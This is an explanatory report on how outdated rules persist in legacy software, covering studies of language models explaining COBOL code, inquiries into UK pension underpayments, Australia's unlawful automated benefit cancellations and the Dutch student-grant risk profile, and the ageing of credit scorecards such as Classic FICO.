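Language models can read far more code than a lawyer and a programmer working together, but their explanations are hard to check. In *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one model to explain the code in 14 open-source projects and another to combine and edit the explanations. They compared the results with the original developers' comments. Their method beat a simpler one by about 13% and 19% on two measures of shared wording, but by only 0.62% on a measure of similar meaning, so the gain in substance may be small. Another model scored their explanations 6.01 out of ten and the simpler method's 5.57.

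To get reliable comments for this comparison, two of the researchers read all 2,316 functions in the projects. They kept only 243, about one in ten, whose comments both considered accurate. So for most of this code, a reviewer has no reliable description to check a model's summary against, and the same may be true of company code.

*Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check summaries of code without a reference description. Several models summarise the same piece of COBOL and another model compares the summaries, on the theory that agreement suggests they are accurate. The method also measures how certain the summarising model was of its wording, and uses a model to identify parts of the code the summary leaves out. The published test, on a demonstration credit card system,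 used only these last two checks. Programmers with at least 15 years of mainframe experience wrote summaries to judge the results by. The text describes 100 pieces of code, but the results table covers only 30. The experts accepted 16 of the 17 summaries that scored high, six of the ten in the middle and none of the three that scored low.

That is useful for deciding which summaries a person should read first. Eight summaries left something out. Three omitted the handling of file errors, three missed branches for unusual cases, and two described data checks incompletely. These omissions are more worrying for anyone looking for stale rules, because legacy rules often sit in such places. Colombo and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot detect an error shared by all the models, including the judge. If every model missed the lender's two-digit month field, their outputs would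 agree, and the summary would score well.

Models can overlook that field because its two-digit limit is in the data division, and a summary of the procedure division alone would describe a check for less than 24 months. In *CoSTAR*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the model the relevant field definitions with an explanation of each. They also had to create training examples, since public COBOL is scarce and almost none of it has summaries at this level. They asked a model to write COBOL solutions to 10,924 programming exercises and kept the 3,764 that passed the exercises' tests. On real company code, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained this way scored about 4% higher on accuracy and 8% higher on completeness than the company's own 235-billion-parameter model.

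Ahmed and Galib (2026), in *AgentModernize*, tested their rule-extraction software on eight synthetic systems they had written, seven from telecommunications and one from banking. Each had 195 to 310 lines of code and 12 to 15 known rules, at least three of which were implicit, meaning that a reader could only infer them from patterns in the code. The software found 92.3% of the known rules, and 90.2% of the rules it reported were real. At those rates, a system with 1,000 rules would yield a list of about 1,023. About 100 of those would be wrong, with nothing in the list to identify them, and 77 real rules would be missing.

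The same software then wrote modern programs from the extracted rules, and these passed an average of only 23% of the tests of equivalent behaviour. Translations from a single request to a model scored 12.4%. These figures are for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and stronger models did better with a single request than with this multi-step method. The other studies also used models that are now old, so current ones probably read COBOL considerably better than these scores suggest.

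Reading code more carefully won't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. The instructions that Infosys, an IT services company, gave its models, reproduced in an appendix by Colombo and colleagues, are a good checklist for extracting what the code does. They require the models to skip no executable line, cover every branch of every condition, expand abbreviated names into plain English, and include the effect of any paragraph the code calls. But the required output has no field for the source of a rule, and the instructions forbid leaving any field empty. They also exclude comment lines from the code listing, though a programmer might have recorded the reason there. An extraction template for finding stale rules would need a field for the authority behind each rule and would have to accept "unknown" as an answer.

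Models can suggest a reason for a rule, often a plausible one. Howard worries that a convincing explanation may be harder to challenge than an obvious gap. If a model's guess is that the branch 14 rule comes from a state lending law, the team will probably keep the rule out of caution, but if the guess is that the rule is redundant, the team may delete it.

### Equal behaviour preserves the mistake

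Most organisations read old code to replace it, and they usually judge the replacement by whether it behaves like the original. The French tax project did this, as do researchers who study translation by language models. *COBOL-Coder* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) scored translations from COBOL to Java by whether they compiled into a runnable program and whether they passed tests. With the best model, 97.9% compiled and about 84% passed, so roughly one translation in seven compiled but failed the tests.

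Ahmed and Galib describe a telecommunications system whose translation compiled normally but had lost an exemption for suspended accounts that had been in use for fifteen years. Comparing how the old and new systems handled those accounts would have caught the error. It is also sensible to change the programming language and the rules separately, because a team that changes both at once will struggle to tell an intended difference from a bug.

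But the test passes a faithful copy with its old mistakes intact, as in the payroll case, and counts a repair as a defect. Suppose the lender moves its program to Java, corrects the cut-off to 600 and replays last year's applications through both versions. The new version gives a different answer for up to 200 applicants, and the test reports each one as a failure. The month field causes a similar problem. An ordinary whole number in Java can hold 102, so a straightforward translation would accept some long-serving employees whom the old program refused. An engineer working through the failures might then add code to drop the leading digit, which would make an unintended effect of 1990s storage a deliberate rule.

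One option is to copy the old behaviour first and correct the rules later. This is reasonable if the second step happens, but by then the project has met its target, the budget has gone, and the people who read the old code have moved on. Howard would have the people responsible for policy decide which rules are still valid before programmers reproduce them. A less demanding option might be to keep the copy faithful but attach the table's third column to it, with a named person and a date for each unanswered question.

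Re-implementing a rule from its legal source offers a different test, because it produces an independent program to compare with the old one. Each difference in their results could come from an error in the old code, the new code or the law itself, and a person has to work out which. Merigoux (2022) writes in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that the machine cannot reason about law, and that the programmer must ensure the program captures both its letter and its intent. A program that exactly followed the published order containing the €459 typing error would have matched the order's letter but not its intent.

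No statute prescribes the 620 cutoff, so the lender cannot check it against one. Reading the code can show that the rule exists, whom it affects, and perhaps when somebody added it. A lawyer would have to judge whether refusing people on that basis is lawful, and the lender would need loan data to learn whether people scoring 610 still default too often.

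## Official inquiries into benefit systems

Learning how an outdated rule lasted so long requires questioning the people involved and reading their correspondence and the case files. When a benefit system goes wrong, an auditor or ombudsman sometimes has the power to do this.

### How an inquiry works

An inquiry normally begins with decisions that somebody already suspects are wrong. The investigators establish what the law required at the time, then work backwards to find out what the agency knew, who asked questions and what answers they got. The Commonwealth Ombudsman handles complaints about Australia's federal agencies. For *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), it sent written questions to two agencies and read emails they had exchanged while one was drafting a bill. For a companion report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), its investigators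 also observed officials interviewing job seekers and read letters the agencies had sent. For its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), the consultancy Deloitte examined the computer system that produced the same decisions. It compared the program and the written rules behind it with the law, and interviewed technical, policy and assurance staff.

Reading internal emails and questioning officials is a good way to find causes. Emails record who wrote what and when, so they can show that an official raised the right question four weeks before a bill reached parliament, and what reply came back. Statistics about the resulting decisions would not include this. Interviews and written answers can also reveal that two teams each believed the other had checked something.

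Official inquiries are a poor way to find out how often old rules go unexamined in benefit systems, because investigators usually follow complaints and seldom look at systems that stayed correct. Most of these inquiries find hurried drafting, divided responsibility and tangled code, but these may be just as common in agencies that never had the problem. Inquiries also depend on the agency's records, and the number of people affected usually comes from the agency's own search of its files.

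### The UK State Pension

The UK pays a State Pension to about 12.4 million people. The amount depends mainly on a person's years of contributions to National Insurance, a tax on earnings. Some people who reached pension age before April 2016 with incomplete records could get more. A married woman could benefit from her husband's contributions once he reached pension age, a widow could inherit some of her husband's entitlement, and some people qualified for an increase at 80.

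A pension could therefore be right when it started and wrong ten years later, because the computer went on paying the existing amount. A caseworker who saw that a later event would matter had to set a prompt by hand, and somebody had to act on it when the date came. In effect, the rule was to keep paying the same amount unless a prompt led to a review. This was based on the assumption that staff would set and act on every prompt.

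*Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021), by the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, describes how this assumption failed. Caseworkers sometimes forgot to set the prompts, and managers gave new claims priority over prompts on old ones. Staff also made mistakes when they acted on prompts, because the instructions were hard to use and they had little training on complex cases. To assess one person, they had to look at three or more computer systems and apply rules that only a small group of specialists fully understood. After the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) moved the work to a few national centres, different teams handled different parts of a case and nobody was responsible for the whole award.

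The department estimated that it had underpaid 134,000 people and owed £1,053 million to those it could trace, an average of about £8,900 each. The oldest underpayment it had found so far dated from 1985. About 53,000 people had missed an increase based on a spouse's record, 44,000 had missed pension inherited from a dead partner, and 37,000 had missed the increase due at age 80. Women make up 90% of the people who receive these types of pension.

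Each award became wrong on its own date, when a husband retired or a pensioner turned 80, without any change to the law or the program. The auditors attributed the underpayments to repeated human error, and thought some error almost inevitable in a system with so much manual review. That is fair, but the clerks' mistakes did lasting damage because the computer kept paying the old amount when nobody intervened. If it had stopped and required a review on a pensioner's 80th birthday, a missed prompt would have led to a delay and a complaint instead of a lasting underpayment.

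#### Who noticed

Pensioners and two people outside the department noticed the underpayments. From January 2020 Steve Webb, a former pensions minister, and Tanya Jefferies, a journalist at the financial website This is Money, sent the department examples of underpaid women. They published an estimate of the total that May. The department began to look into the "potential for error" in April and confirmed a significant problem in August, when it ran a full scan of its computer system for people who might be affected. The fault had lasted about 35 years, and the department confirmed it about seven months after outsiders first sent in examples. Staff could have run a similar scan earlier if anybody had thought to ask for one.

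Complaining did not always work. The BBC's *Catalogue of errors led to £1bn of state pension underpayments* describes Jan Tiernan, an 81-year-old from Fife, who told the department she was entitled to another £30 a week based on her husband's contributions. Officials refused. After nearly 100 pages of correspondence she received £1,280, though she believed the department still owed her more than £17,000. The trade publication Pensions Expert reported that the department had not historically recorded how many people complained of underpayment or how often it paid arrears. Many similar complaints could therefore have reached different officials without anyone counting them.

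#### Why the department's checks missed it

From 2009, quality checkers reviewed recent events on a case, such as a change of address or a spouse's death, but not whether the total payment was right. Most of the underpaid pensioners had been paid too little because nothing had happened on their files.

The department also measured fraud and error by examining samples of cases, and used the results to find the largest losses in its spending. The State Pension error was too small to stand out. Spread evenly over the 36 years from 1985 to 2021, £1,053 million is about £29 million a year, or around 0.03% of the roughly £100 billion the State Pension cost in 2020–21. The true path was surely less even, since spending was far lower in the 1980s and arrears probably built up later. But even if the whole sum had arisen in the last ten years, it would be only about 0.1% of spending a year, the smallest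 figure above zero in a table of error rates given to one decimal place.

About 94,000 of the 134,000 were alive in 2021, or roughly one in 130 of everyone receiving a State Pension, so a random sample of 1,500 pensioners should still have included about eleven of them. Even if the checkers had spotted all eleven, they would have seen a few widows, a few people over 80 and a few married women, each underpaid because a clerk had missed something, and they would have corrected eleven files. To recognise a national problem, somebody had to ask whether the mistakes had a common cause. The auditors found that the department did not ask this about the errors it detected, and recommended that it start.

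Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was harsher in January 2022. It called the lack of measures against the system's known weakness a "fundamental control failure", according to European Pensions' *DWP under scrutiny over 'shameful shambles' on state pension underpayments*. It also complained that the department took underpayments less seriously than overpayments, LBC's *State pension underpayments are 'shameful shambles'* reported. That fits the incentive described earlier for a benefit office whose mistakes save it money.

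#### The correction

The department began reviewing its files in January 2021, planning to use 544 staff and finish by the end of 2023, but the work lasted until March 2025. The auditors found that the same manual processes and misunderstandings of the rules were causing errors in the correction itself. Pensions Age's *Over £800m paid to address state pension underpayments* reports that 877,508 cases were reviewed, and DWP's *State Pension underpayments* reports a final total of 130,948 underpayments worth £804.7 million. The estimated number of people had been close, but the estimated sum was about 30% too high. The final figure lowers the estimated yearly error to about 0.02% of spending.

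Neither total covers everyone who lost money. Before 2008, a woman whose husband reached pension age after her had to make a new claim to benefit from his record. Many may never have known this, but the department left them out because it had made no official error in their cases. It will backdate a new claim by only twelve months. It also does not normally keep records for more than four years after a pensioner or spouse dies, so some of the oldest mistakes can probably no longer be found.

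Meanwhile, another fault emerged. In its annual report, the department acknowledged that about £1 billion was owed to some 187,000 parents, mostly mothers, whose National Insurance records lacked protection for years spent at home with children. Webb, by then a partner at the pensions consultancy LCP, described the department's recent checks as the first proper ones on state pensions in years. By March 2025 officials had sent 370,018 letters, and DWP had found 12,379 underpayments and paid about £104 million. The 2021 inquiry had been thorough about the problem that prompted it but did not search for every error in the State Pension.

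### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

In the British case, a payment became out of date because of a clerk's omission. In Australia, staff followed their instructions, but those instructions no longer matched the law after Parliament changed it.

Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has set penalties for unemployed people who miss appointments, job applications or other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy, private employment agencies supervise most job seekers, and Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on penalties. Each task missed without a valid reason earns a demerit. People with enough demerits enter a "Penalty Zone" if officials have judged them able to meet the requirements. A first failure in this zone costs one week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. After a third, Services Australia cancels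 the payment, and the person must reapply and wait four weeks without money.

After a third failure, an official at Services Australia considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure on the computer, which then cancelled the payment automatically. This correctly implemented the law at the time, because under the Act the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty when there was no reasonable excuse.

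On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may" in the law on cancelling payments. After rejecting a person's excuse, an official now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to that person's circumstances. The notes accompanying the bill give the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. Nobody changed the program, which had been built on the assumption that the law required cancellation once an excuse was rejected. It still cancelled the payment as soon as the failure was recorded, which left no time to consider the person's circumstances. Officials were not considering them anyway.

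#### How two agencies let the change through

According to the Ombudsman, DEWR itself had instructed the lawyers who drafted the amendment. Its officials thought the new wording would bring the law closer to existing practice, and that nothing in the process would need to change. The policy team assumed the department's legal team understood how the automation worked, while the legal team assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The legal team did not consider how the amendment would legally affect automatic cancellations, and told the Ombudsman that nobody had designed it to support automated decisions.

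Services Australia came close to noticing the problem in April 2021, when DEWR sent it a draft. Services Australia staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and wrote that it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met on 27 April. In a follow-up email, DEWR repeated that the bill was meant to support existing processes and recorded that Services Australia had identified no impacts. The bill went to parliament on 27 May. The Ombudsman found no further concerns in the correspondence, and Services Australia could not produce any record of how it had analysed the change.

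The officials inferred the amendment's effect from its purpose, which was to leave practice unchanged, but the effect depends on the words Parliament passed. Their mistake is understandable, since they had a large bill and little time, and it could happen anywhere. The statement that "no process change is expected" probably also discouraged the programmers and testers from checking, because it came from the people who knew the policy best.

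#### Why the internal checks missed it

Both agencies had many checks. DEWR reviewed demerits and penalties, trained the private agencies, and tested each new version of the software against its business rules, the written instructions programmers work from. Services Australia sampled decisions for quality and had a team to investigate cases where a customer had come to serious harm. Section 16 of the agreement between the two agencies required Services Australia to supply case studies of penalties when asked.

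None of these checks compared the program with the amended Act. DEWR's tests could show that the program matched the business rules, but those rules were equally out of date. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions without support in legislation, but they shared the belief that automatic cancellation was lawful, so the cancellations looked correct to them.

Between April 2020 and May 2024, DEWR's own staff found four other errors in the same system. Two had kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. Staff introduced the third while repairing those two, and it failed to release people after the removal of a demerit. The fourth put people in the zone before officials had finished assessing them. In each case staff could see that the program was departing from the department's own policy, whereas in the 2022 case it was doing exactly what they expected.

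Even after an error was found, fixing it could take years. IT staff identified the first of the four in April 2020, and the department released fixes for it in August and September 2023. Together, the first two errors affected an estimated 1,165 people.

The 2022 Act also required DEWR's head to issue a set of safeguards called the Digital Protections Framework. The department's draft included quality checks on the design of automated processes, but DEWR postponed the framework to wait for a government-wide policy on automation. More than three years later, the Ombudsman found that the framework was still not in place. DEWR says it consulted the public on a draft in September 2026.

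#### From discovery to pause

Outside lawyers noticed the mismatch in September 2023, while advising DEWR on a separate matter. By then the program had been cancelling payments unlawfully for about 17 months. It went on for almost ten more:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem |
| About six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for advice |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives the draft advice |
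| 4 July 2024 | DEWR's head pauses these cancellations, without a public announcement |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR briefs the Ombudsman |
| 26 February 2025 | DEWR's head describes the problem to a Senate committee |

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped at once in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. But by March 2024 the department had enough certainty to act, and the Ombudsman thought it had chosen to leave the risk with job seekers instead of taking it on itself. That seems right, since a pause would have done the department little harm. It could have imposed any deserved penalty later, while a person who loses four weeks' income may lose their home.

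Even the pauses were not fully carried out. In September 2024 DEWR paused a related kind of cancellation, which applied to people who did not get back in touch within four weeks of a notice telling them to, but 45 people then lost their payments anyway. In February 2025 Services Australia was still warning job seekers of a possible cancellation that had been on hold for months.

Deloitte found that programmers had changed the system through thousands of lines of hard-coded fixes that bypassed the part meant to hold the rules, and that nobody had kept a map from the code to the law. It found no evidence that the system had ever had a function for discretion. It also concluded that two of the three faults DEWR had publicly described as IT defects were not software faults, because the code was following its 2018 design. This made the reviewers more confident in the program's technical stability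 but less confident in its decisions.

Deloitte reissued that review in September 2025 to correct errors in its citations and reference list, and said the findings had not changed. The review covered neither Services Australia's systems nor decisions by people, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). The Ombudsman's emails are better evidence than the review of how the mismatch arose, but the review is better evidence of why it would be hard to repair.

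#### The people affected and the wider count

The program cancelled 985 payments to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. First Nations Australians made up 46% of these people, compared with about 16% of those using the employment service. Of the people whose payments were cancelled, 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

DEWR then reviewed the files, aiming to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had exercised the discretion properly. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*, reviewers repaid people if the original decision had ignored relevant information in the records, and otherwise invited them to supply more. By 1 December 2025 they had recommended compensation 651 times and repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445, or roughly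 four weeks of benefit.

The figure of 651 suggests that the old rule gave the wrong answer about two times in three, going by the department's reading of its own files. The share could be higher, because the Ombudsman found that the private agencies' records were thin, and the other applicants had to supply evidence about events up to three years old. The Ombudsman judged this neither fair nor reasonable, since the agencies had made the mistake and the job seekers had to prove its effects.

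The same 2022 discretion also applied to other penalties. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers people who lost payments for refusing or leaving a job between April 2022 and December 2025, where officials may not have used their discretion properly. It also covers the four-week cancellations from December 2020 to December 2025, which an IT fault generally triggered too early, by two days according to the Ombudsman's timeline. The department began inviting claims in October 2026. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled in a single year under the rules that returned that month. Not all of those were wrong, but the total shows that the original count of 964 was a poor guide to the size of the problem.

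Those four-week cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026. The cancellations for persistent failure, which started the affair, remain on hold until people make the decisions. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, the head of DEWR, expected this to happen in the first quarter of 2027. By then, it will have taken nearly five years to make the system follow a one-word change to the Act. The Point (2026) reported that the government had set aside A$44 million for repairs and human decision-makers.

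### The Dutch student-grant profile

The Dutch agency DUO pays student grants, and for years it paid more to students who lived away from their parents. Some students claimed the higher rate while living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to choose which students its inspectors would visit. The profile gave higher risk scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those registered close to their parents' address.

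The rules were based on the assumption that students with these traits were more likely to cheat. There is some logic to using distance, since a student registered two streets from their parents has less obvious reason to move out. The case for the other two traits is weaker. Inquiries in 2024 found too little justification for the choice of criteria, so it is hard to say when the assumption failed, or whether it ever held. In 2015 the government replaced the basic grant with loans for new students in higher education but kept it for vocational students. After that, extra points for vocational education would have been less and less useful for distinguishing between grant recipients.

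In June 2023, reporters from the broadcaster NOS, the newspaper *Trouw* and the investigative platform Investico revealed the profile and reported that students with a migration background were heavily over-represented among those whom DUO accused. The government stopped using the profile eleven years after its introduction. It apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, and in November it announced about €61 million in repayments to more than 10,000 students.

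DUO's own results could not have exposed the fault. The profile had no field for ethnicity, so nothing in it looked discriminatory. Inspectors mostly visited students with high scores, so they found fraud mostly among those students, much as the lender learns about defaults only among people it accepts. A profile made of random traits would also have kept producing confirmed cases.

The non-profit Algorithm Audit tested the profile on data about more than 250,000 students, using grouped statistics on their origins from the national statistics office. Students with a non-European migration background received high scores more often than students of Dutch origin. The test did not examine whether the three traits predicted cheating. Finding that out would require visits to a random group of students, whatever their scores.

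### US unemployment insurance in 2020

Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance, and in early 2020 many still used decades-old COBOL programs to do so. The basic rule was to pay a fraction of a worker's previous earnings, often around half, up to a maximum. This rule was still current, but states could no longer assume that new claims would come at a manageable rate or that legislators would give them time to prepare for a new formula.

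In March 2020 new unemployment claims rose from fewer than 300,000 a week to about six million, and Congress wanted to replace the wages that people were losing. Doing that exactly meant paying each person a supplement equal to the lost wage minus the state benefit. COBOL can do that subtraction, but dozens of states would have had to alter old programs, connect them to the right wage records and test the result, and officials warned that many could not do so in time. Congress settled on a flat $600 a week for everybody, roughly the gap between the average wage and the average benefit.

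The flat $600 supplement matched lost wages only for people near the average. A worker who had earned $500 a week and got half of it from the state received $850 with the supplement, or 170% of the old wage. A worker who had earned $1,500 and hit a state maximum of $450 received $1,050, or 70%. *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (Ganong, Noel and Vavra, 2020) calculates that 76% of eligible workers could receive more than they had lost, with a median of 145% of previous earnings. A limit in old software had thus shaped a national policy that millions of people saw as a choice about how generous to be.

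The problems came to light without an inquiry. Claimants could not get through, and in April 2020 the governor of New Jersey publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL. Routine checks had missed the problems because they measured whether the systems paid ordinary claims correctly, and in an ordinary year the systems mostly did.

This is the only one of the four cases with a comparison between places. In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, the economist Michael Navarrete compared how daily credit and debit card spending changed after the national emergency began in states whose benefit systems used COBOL and in states that had replaced it. The method controls for fixed differences between states, such as income, and for shocks that hit the whole country on the same day. Card spending fell by about 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states, and Navarrete links the gap to longer delays in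 paying benefits.

One weakness of the design is that states did not choose their software at random. A state that had put off replacing its system may also have had fewer staff on its phone lines or a different course of the epidemic, and the method does not remove such differences if they began to matter only in March 2020. COBOL is also partly a marker of general neglect, so replacing the language alone might not have closed the gap. The study measures slow payment, which is a drawback of old technology, but does not measure how many old rules in those systems were wrong.

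### The four cases compared

| | UK State Pension | Australian penalties | Dutch student grants | US unemployment insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Keep paying the same amount unless a prompt leads to a review | Cancel the payment once an official rejects the excuse | Send inspectors to students with a high risk score | Pay a fraction of past earnings, up to a maximum |
| Founding assumption | Staff set and act on every prompt | The law leaves no choice | Three traits mark out likely cheats | Claims come steadily and new formulas come with notice |
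| When it failed | From 1985 at the latest, one pension at a time | 8 April 2022 | Unclear; perhaps it never held | March 2020 |
| Who noticed | Pensioners, an ex-minister and a journalist | Outside lawyers working on something else | Journalists | Claimants and state governments |
| How long it took | About 35 years | 17 months to notice, almost 10 more to stop | 11 years | Weeks |
| Why internal checks missed it | They looked at recent events, and the yearly loss was around 0.03% of spending | They compared the program with written rules that were equally out of date | Inspectors mostly saw students whom the profile had picked | They measured ordinary claims in ordinary years |
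| Known scale | 130,948 underpayments, £804.7 million | 985 cancellations, 964 people; other penalties still under review | More than 10,000 students, about €61 million | Card spending about 2.8 points lower in COBOL states |

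## Credit and clinical scores tested against outcomes

Official inquiries usually start after somebody complains. Organisations that use scores should be able to find an outdated rule sooner, because they eventually learn what happened to many of the people they scored and can compare those outcomes with the predictions. Analysts repeatedly made this comparison for two American scores, one for mortgages and one for kidney disease, but both stayed in use for decades.

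### How a scorecard works

A scorecard gives a person points for each of several characteristics and adds them up. To build one, an analyst takes thousands of old loans, divides each characteristic into groups, and compares how many good payers and how many defaulters fall into each group. Suppose 60% of a lender's good payers had no late payment in the previous two years, against 20% of its defaulters. A clean record then triples the odds of repayment. On a scale where every 40 points doubles the odds, it is worth about 63 points. In practice the analyst estimates the points for all the characteristics together, usually by logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Scoring each characteristic separately would count some of the evidence twice, because people who pay late also tend to owe a lot.

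On this scale, a score of 620 corresponds to odds of repayment of nine to one, the 10% default rate in the analyst's old table. At 660 the odds are 18 to one, a default rate of about 5%.

The points and the default rates can go out of date separately. If late payments stop distinguishing good payers from bad ones, the points are wrong and the lender needs a new scorecard. If only the default rates have changed, the lender just has to recount defaults and move its cut-off. The second repair is much cheaper, which helps explain why old scorecards last.

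### How lenders measure ageing

The quickest check compares today's applicants with the people on whom the analyst built the scorecard. Lenders divide the scores into bands and calculate the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is the share of people in a band when the analyst built the scorecard, a is the share now, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ adds up the results for all bands. Each band contributes zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen.

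| Score | Share then (e) | Share now (a) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 620 | 15% | 25% | 0.051 |
| 620–659 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 660–699 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| 700–739 | 20% | 17% | 0.005 |
| 740 and over | 20% | 18% | 0.002 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.069 |

By convention, lenders treat a population stability index under 0.10 as stable, 0.10 to 0.25 as worth investigating, and anything higher as a major change. But a lender's refusal rate can rise from 15% to 25% while the index stays in the stable range. Small samples can also cause false alarms. With ten bands and only 100 new applicants, the index averages about 0.09 by chance alone.

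A lender can also calculate the index every month without waiting for loans to default, because it doesn't use outcomes. But it detects only data drift, so if default rates changed and nothing else did, it would stay at zero.

Lenders have to wait for outcomes before they can test how well a score ranks borrowers. One measure is the Gini coefficient, which is twice the c-statistic minus one, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect ranking. Another is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap at any cut-off between the shares of defaulters and good payers who score below it. If 50% of defaulters and 15% of good payers score under 640, the gap there is 35 points. A third is the share of all defaulters who are in the lowest-scoring tenth of borrowers. According to FICO's *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data*, Fannie Mae and its competitor Freddie Mac specified these three measures when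 they invited new models in 2020, and counted a borrower as a default after a payment 90 days late within 24 months. The newest loans in such a test are therefore at least two years old. None of the three measures shows whether a score is calibrated, so the analyst has to check that separately in each score band.

Finally, a lender can run a challenger, a second model that scores every applicant while the current model still makes the decisions. Two years later, the lender can see which model ranked the borrowers better, but only among the people the current model accepted. US fair-lending rules in Regulation B and banking guidance on models both call for some form of repeated testing.

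### Classic FICO

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and package them for investors. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), took control of both in 2008 and can direct their policies. For decades, lenders that wanted to sell loans to the two companies had to use credit scores from one model, Classic FICO, which the company FICO sells.

Classic FICO is three models, one for each national U.S. credit bureau. Analysts estimated them on data from different periods between 1995 and 2000, according to VantageScore's *The Credit-Scoring Model Used for Mortgage Lending is Outdated*. VantageScore is FICO's main competitor and has an interest in making the models look old, but FICO also says they are more than 20 years old. So lenders in 2026 were still ranking borrowers by patterns from before the 2008 financial crisis, and from before credit bureaus had consistent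 monthly records of people's balances.

FHFA (2022) put the requirement's age at nearly 20 years, while its inspector general put it at nearly 30 in *FHFA's Analysis of Credit Score Models Was Consistent with Applicable Requirements* (2024). Perhaps the longer figure includes earlier versions of the score.

In 2014, former Fannie Mae vice president James Carr objected that the "decades-old" models could not score large numbers of Americans, many of them Black, Latino or young (*Fannie, Freddie urged to adopt more up-to-date credit scoring models*, Los Angeles Times, 2014). FHFA began work on a replacement that year. The dates below come mainly from FHFA's *Credit Scores* and the inspector general.

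| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2014 | FHFA and the two companies start considering newer scores |
| December 2017 | FHFA asks the industry to comment on four options |
| May 2018 | Congress requires a formal process for approving score models |
| August 2019 | FHFA publishes the regulation that sets up the process |
| November 2020 | Classic FICO gets through the new process |
| October 2022 | FHFA approves FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 to replace it |
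| January 2025 | FHFA changes the start date from late 2025 to "to be determined" |
| July 2025 | FHFA decides to let lenders choose Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 |
| April 2026 | A limited group of lenders gets access to VantageScore 4.0 |
| 9 September 2026 | Every approved lender may use it |
| September 2028 | Target for general use of FICO 10T |

FHFA aims to complete the rollout of FICO 10T in September 2028 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). It plans to start a pilot in December 2027 and a limited rollout in April 2028, and cautions that all three dates may change. It expects to retire Classic FICO eventually but has set no date.

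People examined the Classic FICO rule and still kept it. FHFA's *Credit Score Request For Input* (2017) reported that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had compared Classic FICO with two newer scores, FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0, and found "only marginal benefits" in changing. According to American Banker's *FHFA seeks input on Fannie and Freddie's credit score models*, FHFA thought the old model predicted risk adequately and the newer ones were slightly more accurate. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Now Permitted To Use Classic FICO Model* (2020) reported that Classic FICO had passed the process Congress ordered that year, so the companies could keep using it while they assessed possible successors.

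The 2018 law probably slowed the change it was meant to bring about. FHFA had planned to decide on a new score that year, but stopped in July to write the regulation, and the decision came four years later. The regulation required each company to test every model's accuracy, reliability and integrity in isolation, then estimate how the model would affect the company's own systems and the mortgage industry.

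The inspector general found that FHFA's staff had considered everything the regulation required but had not recorded the conclusion, required by law, that using the new models was consistent with the companies' safe operation. The investigators had to infer it from interviews. Without a written record, someone asking in 2045 why FHFA allowed two new scores would have the same difficulty as the lender's reviewer looking for the reason behind 620. The inspector general recommended that FHFA record such conclusions in future.

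### Why an examined score stayed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had less to gain from a better credit score because they had other ways to judge borrowers. In 2000, Fannie Mae replaced the score inside its automated underwriting system with a risk model built on its own loans. After that, it used the outside score to set a minimum for borrowers, price loans and inform investors. Kaul and Goodman (2018), housing researchers at the Urban Institute, described the score at Fannie Mae as mainly a check that the borrower had at least 620. Freddie Mac did use the score in underwriting, along with several dozen other attributes.

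Because of this division of work, Classic FICO's age cost the companies little, but a minimum score does most of its harm to the applicants it excludes. An applicant with a Classic FICO of 610 could not benefit from Fannie Mae's better model, because the minimum applied regardless of that model's result. In late 2025, the companies removed the minimum from automated underwriting, 25 years after Fannie Mae built its replacement.

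Investors had stronger reasons to keep the old score. They buy securities backed by thousands of mortgages, and they have learned to associate each Classic FICO value with a certain chance of default or early repayment. In an example from Kaul and Goodman, the same borrower might score 700 on Classic FICO, 705 on VantageScore 3.0 and 710 on FICO 9, with each score meaning a 5% chance of default. Translating between two of these scores is easy, but only for someone who has both for the same loans.

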